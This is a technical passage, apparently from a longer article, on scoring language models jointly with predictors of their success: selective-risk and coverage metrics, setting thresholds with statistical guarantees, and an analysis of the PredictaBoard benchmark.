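Here t is the chance of success at which accepting an instance breaks even, so λ = t / (1 − t). For any fixed t, U ranks pairs in the same order as the value does. It also stays between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to average over several possible choices of t.

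Averaging is what Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend when the exact cost is unknown. The evaluator decides which costs are plausible and how likely each is, then computes the average benefit to a user who makes the best decision at each cost. For the four pairs, with every t in the range equally likely, the average U is:

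| Pair | t from 0 to 1 | t from 0.5 to 1 | t from 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.320 | 0.090 | 0 |
| A + P | 0.331 | 0.113 | 0.028 |
| A + Q | 0.337 | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| B + R | 0.304 | 0.138 | 0.049 |

B + R comes last in the first column because that column includes users who care less about an error than about a right answer. B + R comes first without those users.

The first column also has a simple formula. If the user accepts an instance whenever its predicted probability p is at least t, then averaged over all t, a success contributes p − p²/2 and a failure contributes −p²/2. Added up over the test set, this gives:

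average U = ½ × (accuracy − Brier score)

Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy gives a joint score that no longer ranks an always-failing model first. Such a model scores at most 0, which is no better than rejecting everything. The joint score assumes that all values of t are equally likely, an assumption that Schneider and colleagues criticise as uninformative.

They also prove that, in the decisions they studied where each case has a separate cost, the area under the retention curve, an area score of this family, can't reproduce the ranking from any such average of costs. Changing one prediction in those decisions affects only the result for that case, but its effect on an area score also depends on where the other predictions rank.

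Their practical evidence is weaker. In a case study of a wind farm that bids to supply electricity only when its forecast is certain enough, they compared each score's ranking of models with the ranking by actual payoff. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none, their own scores had a median of 0.16 and the area score had −0.07. Even the best scores in that test were of little use for predicting which model would earn the most.

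### Which score to use

What the user knows should decide the score:

- With a known error limit, use coverage at tolerance. Add the coverage at slightly stricter and looser limits, because it can drop from 70% to zero between them.
- With a fixed capacity for reviewing rejected cases, use accuracy at the coverage that leaves that many.
- With a known price for errors, use the value at the best threshold.
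- With a range of possible limits, coverages or prices, average over that range only.
- With no idea of the use, publish the full curves, with AUARC and AUGRC as summaries.

For a range of coverages, Galil and colleagues average the selective risk over just those coverages. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC along the same lines. For the four pairs, the average selective risk is:

| Pair | Coverage 40% to 60% | Coverage 70% to 100% |
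|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| A + P | 6.3% | 17.2% |
| A + Q | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| B + R | 2.0% | 22.1% |

B + R is the best pair in the lower range and the worst in the upper one, which a single area over the whole curve doesn't show. Coverage can also be averaged over a range of tolerances. From 2% to 10%, the average is 60% for B + R, 31% for A + P, 18% for A + Q and zero for A alone.

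The evaluator should choose the score and the range before seeing the results. Someone who chose afterwards could make either A + Q or B + R the winner among the four pairs. Small differences in score may also be due to chance, especially for scores that depend on a few failures near the top of the list.

### Easy and low-value instances

As written, all these scores give every instance equal weight, so a pair can get high coverage by handling the easy or unimportant part of the work. Suppose a clerk would need one minute for each of the 600 invoices that the model reads for the accounts department, and four minutes for each of the 400 it leaves. Coverage is 60%, but the model saves the clerk only 600 of 2,200 minutes, or 27%. If most of the 600 also came from one supplier with a fixed layout, a simple script might have saved nearly as much time.

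Some errors are also more harmful than others. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that AURC gives two systems the same score if their failures are at the same positions in the ranking, even if one system's failures are far more harmful. The AURC formula uses only those positions. Coverage at tolerance, AUARC and AUGRC have the same limitation when every failure counts as 1.

Different costs also call for different thresholds. If a wrong answer to question i costs Lᵢ and an unnecessary refusal costs C, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least:

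(Lᵢ − C) / (1 + Lᵢ)

When refusals carry no penalty, this is the earlier threshold λ / (1 + λ) with a separate λ for each question. A single threshold for all questions would be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

Lei and colleagues estimated how much harm a wrong answer would do on each of 15,000 questions by having language models compare the questions in groups of four and pick the most and least harmful to get wrong. On 1,500 of the questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with an order based on the judgments of 25 people. They scored 20 language models. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.823 vs. 0.730), although it answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly (62% vs. 75%).

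Unequal penalties for errors explain only part of that gap. Half of the questions should be refused, for instance because they rest on a false premise, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92% of those while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. The comparison shows that accuracy on answerable questions is a poor guide to this score, but it doesn't show how much the ranking would change if only the penalties were made equal.

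An evaluator who knows how many minutes or dollars are at stake in each instance can weight instances by that amount instead of counting them equally. Weighted coverage is then the accepted share of the total weight, and generalised risk is the total weight of accepted errors per instance. Without such data, a breakdown of the accepted region by type of instance would at least show whether it includes the work the user wants done.

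## Setting the threshold and putting error bars on the score

All the scores so far are computed from test results that the evaluator has already seen. Coverage at tolerance computed this way uses a threshold that can only be found from those results, but a user has to pick a threshold before seeing any outcomes. The score therefore usually overstates how well the pair would perform for a user.

The search tries every threshold and keeps the largest coverage that passes, so a lucky pass at any one threshold can inflate the score. For a model with a true error rate of 6%, an uninformative predictor and a tolerance of 5%, the correct coverage is 0. But in a test on 1,000 instances, the first 500 on the list will contain 25 or fewer failures, which is within the tolerance, about one time in five. At least a fifth of such tests would therefore report a coverage of 50% or more, and about one in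 ten would report 100%.

Even with a good predictor, if a threshold only just meets the limit on the data used to choose it, its error rate on new data is about as likely to be over the limit as under it. This happened with GPT-4's thresholds in the study by Jung and colleagues.

### Three splits

The remedy is to divide the labelled instances into three parts at random and use each for one job:

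1. Train the predictor on the first split. Settle every other design choice here too, such as which of several predictors to use.
2. Run the finished predictor on the second split and choose the threshold.
3. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to the third split. Report the coverage there and the realised error, meaning the selective risk on that split.

Suppose the accounts department has 1,000 invoices in each split and a tolerance of 2%. On the second split, a threshold of 0.88 accepts 620 invoices with 12 errors, or 1.9%. On the third, the same threshold accepts 611 invoices with 16 errors. The department should report both the coverage of 61% and the realised error of 2.6%, because a pair can gain coverage by exceeding the tolerance. It cannot now tighten the threshold to make the third split pass, because it would then be using that split to set the threshold instead of to test it.

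Related instances should stay on the same side of the split between the data used to set the threshold and the data used to test it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, had five language models answer the same 500 mathematics problems and tested rules for deciding which answers to accept. Rules based on a language model acting as judge accepted 76.2% of the answers on average when the same problems appeared on both sides of the split, and 66.2% when they did not. Part of the drop may come from having fewer answers to set the rule on, but a user with new problems should expect an acceptance rate closer to 66.2%.

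### How many accepted instances are enough

A realised error of zero on a few dozen instances proves little. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors among n accepted instances is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below e, the evaluator needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 5%, this takes 59 accepted instances without an error. A limit of 1% takes 299, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers.

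Each error that does turn up raises the requirement:

| Errors among accepted instances | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | about 16,960 |

These are accepted instances, so the test set has to be larger. Getting 299 of them takes about 500 test instances at 60% coverage and about 3,000 at 10%.

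For a rough error bar, use the standard error of a proportion. With 600 accepted instances and 5% errors, it is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 600) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The true rate could plausibly be from 3.3% to 6.7%. To claim with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, the evaluator could see at most 20 errors among the 600, or 3.3%. The invoice pair from the beginning, with 12 errors among 600, has a measured risk of 2%, but the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 3.2%. To claim a rate below 2%, the evaluator would have needed to see six errors or fewer.

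The number of accepted instances needed to show that the error rate is within the limit grows fastest when the measured rate is close to that limit. With a limit of 5%, 208 accepted instances are enough if the measured rate is 2.4%. A measured rate of 4% needs about 1,350, and 4.5% needs more than 5,000.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

This arithmetic holds for a single threshold fixed in advance. But the user tries many thresholds on the second split, and some may pass by luck, so a guarantee has to account for this.

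Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method called selection with guaranteed risk. For each threshold it tries, it counts the n accepted instances and the x errors among them, then finds the error rate b at which so few errors would be improbable:

Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to x

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j instances out of n, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, such as 5%. The true error rate is below b with confidence 1 − δ. If b is below the target, the method tries a looser threshold. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 instances take 13 steps. The method divides δ by the number of steps.

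The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment used a classifier with 93.5% accuracy. It set thresholds on about 5,000 photographs, requiring 99.9% confidence that the error rate would stay below a target, and checked them on another 5,000. With a 1% target, coverage on the second set was 78.6% and the error rate was 0.92%. With a 5% target, coverage was 96.0% and the error rate was 4.86%. The measured error rate stayed below the target in all 38 combinations of dataset, network and target in the paper.

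The published margins look too thin for the stated confidence. At the 1% target, the chosen threshold accepted about 3,911 photographs, with 31 errors, on the data used to set it. The formula gives a bound of about 1.3% at 99.9% confidence, even before correcting for the 13 search steps, but the paper reports 0.99%. The proof also assumes each threshold is fixed, although the search picks later thresholds based on earlier results.

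Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the second difficulty by fixing the list of thresholds beforehand. For each threshold, the method calculates the chance of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly at the tolerance. This is the p-value. There are then two simple ways to allow for the number of thresholds:

- The Bonferroni correction passes a threshold if its p-value is at most δ divided by the length of the list. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, a list of 20 thresholds raises the error-free requirement from 59 accepted instances to 117, and a list of 1,001 raises it to 194.
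- Fixed-sequence testing goes through the list in an order chosen in advance, usually from strict to loose. It uses the full δ each time and stops at the first failure.

With confidence 1 − δ, every threshold that passes is within the tolerance, so the user can take the one with the largest coverage. Fixed-sequence testing needs to start at a threshold that accepts enough instances to pass. A threshold that accepts only 40 can't pass a 5% limit even with no errors, so starting there would end the search immediately. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. That minimum was enough for their looser settings of 15% tolerance and 90% confidence, under which a threshold can pass with one error in 25 images.

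Lee and colleagues tested 23 acceptance rules on 15 splits. At a target of 0.5%, approving any rule whose measured risk was within the target, without a correction, yielded a rule on every split, but the approved rules exceeded the target on the test data. With the Bonferroni correction, only five splits had a rule that passed, and none of those exceeded the target. The other ten splits could not have passed because they had only about 1,160 answers for setting the rule, and with 23 rules, even an error-free one would have needed 1,224 accepted answers. At a target of 1.5%, all 15 splits passed, with an average coverage of 76.1%, and none exceeded the target.

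Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, because it keeps the error rate within the tolerance only on average over repetitions of the whole procedure. The error rate at any particular threshold may exceed the tolerance. The original method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but selective risk can sometimes rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective prediction by correcting for how far the chosen threshold moves when one instance is left out.

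In a test that used 1,000 ImageNet images to set the threshold, with a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was 0.6 percentage points. It raised average selective accuracy from just under 90% to just over. Learn then Test, at 90% confidence, was much more conservative, and its results varied more. A guarantee that holds on average may suit a company that sets separate thresholds at hundreds of sites and cares about total errors. A hospital with one threshold has more reason to choose Learn then Test's stronger guarantee.

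### Identifying molecules at a stated error rate

*When should we trust the annotation?* reports coverage in this way for models that identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into. Each model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules per spectrum. The study chose the confidence score on a validation set, then set the threshold on half of 17,556 test spectra, using selection with guaranteed risk at 99.9% confidence. It measured coverage and realised error on the other half.

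The better of its two models ranked the right molecule first for 17.4% of the spectra and in the top 20 for 57.0%. These are separate definitions of success in the table.

| Error tolerance | Coverage, right molecule first | Realised error | Coverage, right molecule in top 20 | Realised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 64.9% | 28.0% |
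| 40% | 13.1% | 38.7% | 88.4% | 37.7% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 47.6% | almost 100% | 42.8% |

The realised error is below the tolerance in every row. The gap is widest where the model accepts few spectra, because the method has to leave a wide margin when there are so few accepted instances. At a tolerance of 15%, for example, the model accepted 1.8% of the spectra (about 158) under the stricter definition, and the realised error was 5.7%.

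The model's low accuracy accounts for much of the low coverage. Even with perfect ordering, at a tolerance of 20% the model could cover only about 22% of the spectra under the stricter definition and 71% under the looser one. It covered 5.1% and 42.5%, so a better predictor or more data could raise both figures substantially. In the last row, the model's error rate without a predictor is 43%, which is already within the tolerance, so a predictor adds little.

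### When the guarantee stops applying

All of these guarantees assume that new instances come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold. If the accounts department takes on a supplier with an unusual invoice layout, the 95% confidence no longer applies to that supplier's invoices. The guarantees also cover accepted instances only as a group, so accepted handwritten invoices could fail 20% of the time even when the accepted region meets a 2% limit overall.

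The predictor's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. *When to Forget* (2026) makes this point about fixed-sequence testing, which it uses to decide when an AI agent may discard part of its working context. The method's guarantee requires independent calibration tasks, drawn and measured in the same way as future ones, and it applies to each underlying model separately. A user who switches to a new version of a model or retrains the predictor should therefore set the threshold again.

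Answers in a benchmark are often not independent. The 17,556 mass spectra come from only 2,998 molecules. In the mathematics test of Lee and colleagues, errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. The test has an average of 4.65 answers per problem, so by the usual survey formula its 2,326 answers carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. When Lee and colleagues recalculated their bounds by counting each problem once, every bound became wider, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

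### Comparing pairs on the same instances

To compare two pairs, an evaluator should test them on the same instances and put an error bar on the difference between their scores. Some instances are hard for every model, and the effect of drawing more or fewer of them largely cancels out in the difference.

Suppose one pair accepts 600 of 1,000 instances at its fixed threshold and another accepts 550. If we treat the results as separate tests, the 5-point gap has a standard error of 2.2 points. But suppose the pairs disagree on only 90 instances, 70 accepted by the first pair alone and 20 by the second alone. Then the standard error of the gap is 0.9 points, which makes the difference much more convincing.

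For scores without a simple formula, resampling does the same job:

1. Draw as many instances as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score every pair on this same draw.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more, and look at the spread of the difference between pairs.

If several instances belong to one problem or molecule, resampling should draw them as a group. Resampling the second split as well, and setting the threshold again each time, includes the threshold's uncertainty in the error bars. Dividing the data before resampling keeps copies of one instance from landing in both splits.

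Coverage at tolerance can jump between draws. In the earlier example with models A and B, A + P just meets a 5% tolerance. Its coverage would be about 50% in slightly more than half of the draws and zero in the rest. The average would be around 27%, but the pair almost never has that coverage in a single draw. Reporting how often each pair comes first is more informative. B + R would lead in more than 99% of draws at this tolerance, and A + Q in about 97% at a tolerance of 10%. Area scores such as AURC jump less, although Zhou and colleagues show that estimates of AURC from small samples are biased.

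With many pairs, some differences will look significant by chance. Thirteen pairs allow 78 comparisons, and the 492 in PredictaBoard allow more than 120,000. The Holm correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. With 78 comparisons and a 5% significance level, the smallest must be at most 0.05/78, the next at most 0.05/77, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit.

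Traub and colleagues used this correction when they tested how stable their rankings of 13 confidence scores were. However, they applied the significance test to the resamples as if each were new data. With enough resamples, even a tiny difference becomes significant in such a test, so their rankings may be less certain than they appear. They also found a few cases where one score beat its neighbour in the test but had a worse average rank, and they advise against picking a single best score from the ranking alone.

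### The luck of the winner

The top-ranked pair is probably both good and lucky. If 20 pairs all had a true coverage of 50%, and each was measured on 1,000 instances with an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the best would have a measured coverage of about 53% on average. With 492 such pairs, the best would reach almost 55%. Pairs that share instances and models also share some of their luck, which makes the effect smaller, but the winner's score will still tend to fall on new data.

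The cleanest solution is to choose the winner on the second split and report only its result on the third. If there is too little data for that, the evaluator can choose a winner in each resample and score it on the instances that resample leaves out, about 37% of the total. A published ranking should also mark the pairs that are statistically indistinguishable from the leader.

Acceptance rules should also be designed and certified on separate data. Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison with the rules chosen on one set of problems and certified on another. At the 1.5% target, their method passed in 10 of 20 repeats, whereas it had passed on all 15 splits in the original comparison. The best competing method they tested this way passed in 8. Counting failures as zero, average coverage was 38.2% for their method, down from 76.1% originally, and 25.7% for the competitor. Some of the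 fall comes from having fewer answers left for certification, but the original result clearly depended on rules designed with knowledge of the data.

### Signs that a result won't last

If the winner changes when the evaluator divides the data differently, the test is too small to determine which entrant is better. A quick check is to split the data 20 different ways and count how often each entrant wins.

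The score is also less reliable when coverage depends on a handful of errors. In the ten-instance example used to draw the curve, coverage at a 10% tolerance was 30%. Removing the failure in fourth place would raise it to seven out of nine, or 78%. An evaluator can test for this by removing the most confident failures one at a time and seeing how much the score changes. Angelopoulos finds that the threshold is most unstable when the measured risk stays close to the tolerance over a long stretch of the list, or comes close to it in two separate places. In either case, one instance can move the threshold a long way.

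Confident failures are also worth checking by hand, because the answer key may be wrong, as it was for some of the CIFAR-10 photographs in the comparison by Traub and colleagues. In that comparison, four failures caused the first four peaks in one classifier's risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. At strict tolerances, wrong labels can decide the comparison. If 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to fail on 1% of instances, and no pair can be shown to meet a 0.5% limit unless its predictor happens to reject the mislabelled instances.

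Correcting only the labels that hurt a favoured pair would bias the result. The evaluator should check every pair's confident failures without knowing which pair each came from. The evaluator should also check a random sample of accepted successes, since labelling mistakes can also make a failure look like a success.

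## How PredictaBoard ranks pairs, and what it found

PredictaBoard scores language models jointly with predictors of their success. Pacchiardi and colleagues released it in February 2025 with results for 492 model-predictor pairs. With an error tolerance of 20%, the best pairs could attempt a large share of the test questions. That share fell sharply at a tolerance of 10% and was close to zero below 5%.

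### From test results to a ranking

The benchmark starts from records of which questions each of 41 language models got right. The questions come from two existing tests:

- MMLU-Pro, with 11,383 exam-style questions, most of which offer ten possible answers
- BIG-Bench Hard, with 5,761 questions from tasks on which earlier language models did worse than the average person

The ranking then takes five steps:

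1. Divide MMLU-Pro into training, validation and test splits. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this once, and every entrant uses the same splits.
2. Train predictors for each model on its successes and failures in the training split. The baseline predictors combine one of four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with one of three standard classifiers, which makes 12 predictors per model.
3. Have each predictor give a probability of success to every question in the test split.
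4. Compute each pair's coverage at tolerances of 20%, 10% and 5%, and rank the pairs separately at each. PredictaBoard labels these scores by the required accuracy, as the 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 PVR.
5. Repeat the ranking on BIG-Bench Hard, which none of the predictors has trained on.

The benchmark includes the records, so someone with a new predictor doesn't have to run any of the 41 models if the predictor needs only the question text. Someone with a new model can run it on the questions and train the baseline predictors with the supplied code. Either half of a pair can therefore improve without the other. But the test outcomes are also public, so an entrant could tune a predictor to them, even by accident.

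The paper's description implies that the threshold for each PVR is chosen using the test outcomes, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than a user would get by setting the threshold in advance. An entrant can avoid this by fixing the threshold on the validation split.

### What a predictor may use

A predictor may use the question and the model's activations while the model reads the question, but nothing the model writes in reply. This rules out verifiers and the method in the ImageNet comparisons, which used each classifier's confidence in its own answer as the predictor.

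Predicting success before the run avoids wasted runs and persuasive wrong answers. It also suits AI agents, which take actions while they run. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a prediction has to come before the run to stop an agent from doing something undesirable.

The rule probably also lowers the scores, because judging a finished answer is easier than predicting whether it will be correct. A user who can run the model on every question might get more coverage from it than its PVR suggests.

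None of the baselines used activations. For closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, only the developer could enter a predictor that did.

### AUARC and Winkler's score

PredictaBoard reports AUARC alongside PVR for users who have no particular error limit. The two metrics can favour quite different pairs. For example, under the assumptions set out below, a model with 70% accuracy whose predictor has an AUROC of 0.7 gets an AUARC of about 0.82, the same as a model with 82% accuracy and an uninformative predictor. At an error tolerance of 20%, the user can give the second model all the questions but the first only 60% of them. At 10%, the first model still covers 13% of the questions, while the second covers none.

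A separate measure, Winkler's score, evaluates the predictor alone. It corrects the Brier score for the model's average success rate, c, so that predictors of different models are comparable. For a prediction p, the score on one instance is:

- if the model succeeds: [(1 − c)² − (1 − p)²] / T
- if the model fails: (c² − p²) / T

The numerator of each fraction is the squared error of always predicting c, minus the predictor's own squared error. The denominator, T, is the largest possible reduction in squared error for a prediction on the same side of c as p. It equals (1 − c)² when p is at least c, and c² when p is below c. The predictor's overall score is the average of these fractions over all instances.

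For the invoice model, c is 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.75 if the model succeeds and −4.25 if it fails. If such predictions are right 90% of the time, they average:

0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 4.25 = 0.25

This figure is simpler to calculate when the predictor is calibrated. Each instance then contributes, on average, the square of the prediction's distance from c, measured as a fraction of the distance from c to 1 (or to 0, if the prediction is below c). If c is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 is halfway from c to 1, so it contributes 0.5 squared, or 0.25. A prediction of 0.4 is halfway from c to 0, so it also contributes 0.25.

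The four example pairs from earlier have these scores:

| Pair | Winkler's score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0.50 |
| A + P | 0.30 | 0.734 |
| A + Q | 0.29 | 0.7625 |
| B + R | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Winkler's score puts P slightly ahead of Q, while AUROC puts Q ahead. P's upper band is three quarters of the way from A's average success rate to certainty, and squaring that distance helps P. Like AUROC, Winkler's score can compare predictors but not rank model-predictor pairs.

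### Most of the predictors were weak

Most of the baseline predictors did little better than guessing. The best reached an AUROC of about 0.7 and a Winkler's score of about 0.15. If a predictor is calibrated, a Winkler's score of 0.15 means its predictions are typically about 39% of the way from the average to certainty. The invented predictor P does better on both measures.

PredictaBoard's project page says the top pairs perform well at a required accuracy of 0.8. The best pair at that level was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with one of the simpler predictors, a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and logistic regression turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability.

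The paper shows the PVRs in charts and doesn't print the values, but a rough calculation shows what to expect from predictors of this quality. Suppose the scores of a model's successes and of its failures each follow a bell curve, with the same width. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, then depends only on AUROC:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A threshold t accepts a share 1 − Φ(t − d) of the successes and 1 − Φ(t) of the failures. Coverage is the total share accepted at the loosest threshold that still meets the tolerance.

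| Model's accuracy | Predictor's AUROC | 0.8 PVR | 0.9 PVR | 0.95 PVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 60% | 13% | 1% |
| 75% | 0.70 | 82% | 24% | 3% |
| 70% | 0.80 | 78% | 43% | 18% |
| 70% | 0.90 | 85% | 66% | 49% |
| 70% | 1 (perfect ordering) | 88% | 78% | 74% |

These are not PredictaBoard's results, and real scores may not follow bell curves. But in the first two rows, as in the published findings, coverage is useful at 0.8, falls sharply at 0.9 and is almost zero at 0.95. (A calibrated predictor in the first row would have a Winkler's score of about 0.13, which is also close to the best baselines.) The drop is therefore roughly what to expect from an AUROC of 0.7 when the model gets a quarter or more of the questions wrong.

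The table also suggests that whether to improve the model or the predictor depends on how many errors the user tolerates. At a 20% error tolerance, raising accuracy by five points increases coverage slightly more than raising the AUROC from 0.7 to 0.8. At 10%, the better predictor helps much more, giving 43% coverage compared with 24% for the more accurate model. At 5%, the model is usable only with a better predictor.

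Rankings at 0.95 also rest on very few questions. A coverage of 1% would be 114 questions on all of MMLU-Pro, and the test split contains only part of it. With 114 accepted questions, two errors would be too many to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Many pairs near the top of that ranking could have swapped places by luck.

### The top pairs all used accurate models

The order of the pairs changed with the required accuracy, as it did for A + Q and B + R. But the leading pairs at every level used models in the top quarter for accuracy, roughly the ten most accurate of the 41. Pacchiardi and colleagues motivated the benchmark with a 50% accurate system that beats a 66% accurate one, but their results showed no reversal as dramatic.

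This is less of a blow to joint scoring than it seems, because the weak predictors left little room for anything else. On the bell-curve assumption, a less accurate model would need these AUROCs to match the coverage of a 70% accurate model whose predictor has an AUROC of 0.7:

| Accuracy of the rival | AUROC needed at 20% tolerance | AUROC needed at 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
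| 50% | 0.96 | 0.80 |

No baseline came near 0.83. Giving one model the best predictor in the study and another a mediocre one could make up for a small gap in accuracy, but not a large one. The results therefore show that accuracy matters most when every predictor reads only the question text and predicts poorly. They don't show what would happen if some models had good predictors.

These results also don't rule out closer competition among the top models. The top ten differ in accuracy too, and the most accurate of them may not have come first at every level. For someone choosing a model, it makes sense to start with the most accurate few and use the joint score to choose among them. Searching all 41 for an unusually predictable weak model would have been a waste of time here.

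Larger differences in predictability occur elsewhere. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions two entrants in the Animal AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents navigate a simulated arena. Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict. The paper suggests that Juohmaru could be preferable, though it doesn't report how many tasks each would cover at a given tolerance.

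### The test on unfamiliar questions

PVRs were lower on BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs led. The benchmark has no BIG-Bench Hard results for the GPT-4o models, so the pair that led on MMLU-Pro at 0.8 could not have led here. The change of leaders is therefore poor evidence for what the project page takes it to suggest, that the best pairs on familiar questions may not be the ones that generalise best, though that could still be true.

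The missing models also make the fall in PVR harder to interpret, because some of it may come from losing the strongest ones. A fairer comparison would use only models with results on both tests and show each one's accuracy next to its coverage.

Some of the difficulty may come from the questions, because several BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only two possible answers, such as yes or no. A model that guesses on these will be right about half the time, and a predictor can't tell in advance which guesses will be right. In MMLU-Pro, a random guess among ten options is right only one time in ten.

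Still, it is plausible that the baseline predictors generalise badly. Cencerrado and colleagues, who include Pacchiardi, trained much the same kind of predictor, a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings of 3,072 numbers. They compared it with a linear probe on the model's activations, which PredictaBoard's rules allow. Both learned from trivia questions, and then faced new sets. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models, the AUROCs were:

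| Test questions | Embeddings of the question | Model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.583 | 0.708 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Olympic medals | 0.568 | 0.770 |
| Grade-school mathematics problems | 0.573 | 0.499 |

Embeddings did better for the other five models on the trivia questions, but activations did better for all six on the city and birth-year questions. Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that the embedding predictor learns surface patterns in the questions, which no longer help predict success when the subject changes. The probe performed as well with about 2,560 labelled questions as with the full 48,540.

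The performance of an entrant with access to activations might therefore drop less on BIG-Bench Hard than the baselines' did. The last row is a reason for doubt, because neither method got an AUROC above 0.61 on the mathematics problems for any of the six models, and much of BIG-Bench Hard also requires multi-step reasoning. Cencerrado and colleagues report only AUROC, so their results don't show how much coverage the probes would add.

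### What the benchmark leaves open

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrative and their predictors as baselines for others to improve on. The project page leaves stricter accuracy requirements to future research. The low coverage at 0.9 and 0.95 is a result for 12 simple predictors, so better predictors might raise it for the same models.

The design has other limits. Both tests consist of questions with a known right answer, and each answer counts as either right or wrong. Real requests are often longer and vaguer, and some errors are worse than others. So a pair's PVR on MMLU-Pro doesn't give the share of a user's work that the pair could handle.

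The requirements of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 suit models that are wrong fairly often. A model with more than 90% accuracy has a 0.8 PVR and a 0.9 PVR of 100%, whatever its predictor, so only the 0.95 requirement would separate such models. A benchmark for them would need requirements such as 0.98 or 0.99, as well as more questions and cleaner answer keys.

### Newer models and better predictors

The models in PredictaBoard date from 2024, so its ranking doesn't show which model to use now. Many newer models reason at length before answering, which affects both the model and its success predictor. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning. They gave it mathematics problems, took a majority vote over five answers, and predicted success from its activations before it began to answer.

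| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

With more reasoning, the model became more accurate, but the linear probe became worse at predicting its successes. At a tolerance of 10%, the probe's decline makes no difference to a user of the high setting, who can accept every answer. At 5%, whether the extra reasoning helps seems to depend on the predictor. On the bell-curve assumption, going from low to high reasoning would reduce coverage from about 55% to 47% with the linear probe, but raise it from about 58% to 82% with the neural network.

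These coverages are rough estimates. The AUROCs are averages over three sets of problems, one of which (AIME 2025) has only 30, and with so few failures each figure is uncertain. But the estimates show why a ranking of older models can't be assumed to apply to newer ones, even if the newer ones are consistently more accurate.

Predictors have also done better on other tests. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives results for ADeLe, a framework that rates each question by how much it demands of 18 abilities, such as quantitative reasoning. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicts success from those ratings. The comparison covers 15 models on 20 benchmarks and includes two other predictors:

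| Predictor | GPT-4o, familiar tasks | GPT-4o, new tasks | Average, familiar tasks | Average, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on ability ratings | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Random forest on word embeddings | 0.852 | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.788 |

Most of the gap between 0.7 and 0.88 probably comes from the difference in tests rather than from better prediction. The word embeddings in the second row are simpler than OpenAI's, but they still reach 0.852 for GPT-4o. The 20 benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a predictor can do well just by recognising which kind of task a question belongs to. MMLU-Pro on its own has fewer such clues. A fairer measure of what the ability ratings add is their lead over the embeddings in the same test, which averages 0.03 on familiar tasks and 0.07 on new ones.

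The higher figures apply, though, if a user's own work is as varied as those 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o was right on 71.3% of the ADeLe questions. For a predictor with an AUROC of 0.852 on new tasks, the bell-curve calculation gives coverage of about 59% at a 10% tolerance and 36% at 5%, much more than an AUROC of 0.7 would allow.

### Whether anyone took it up

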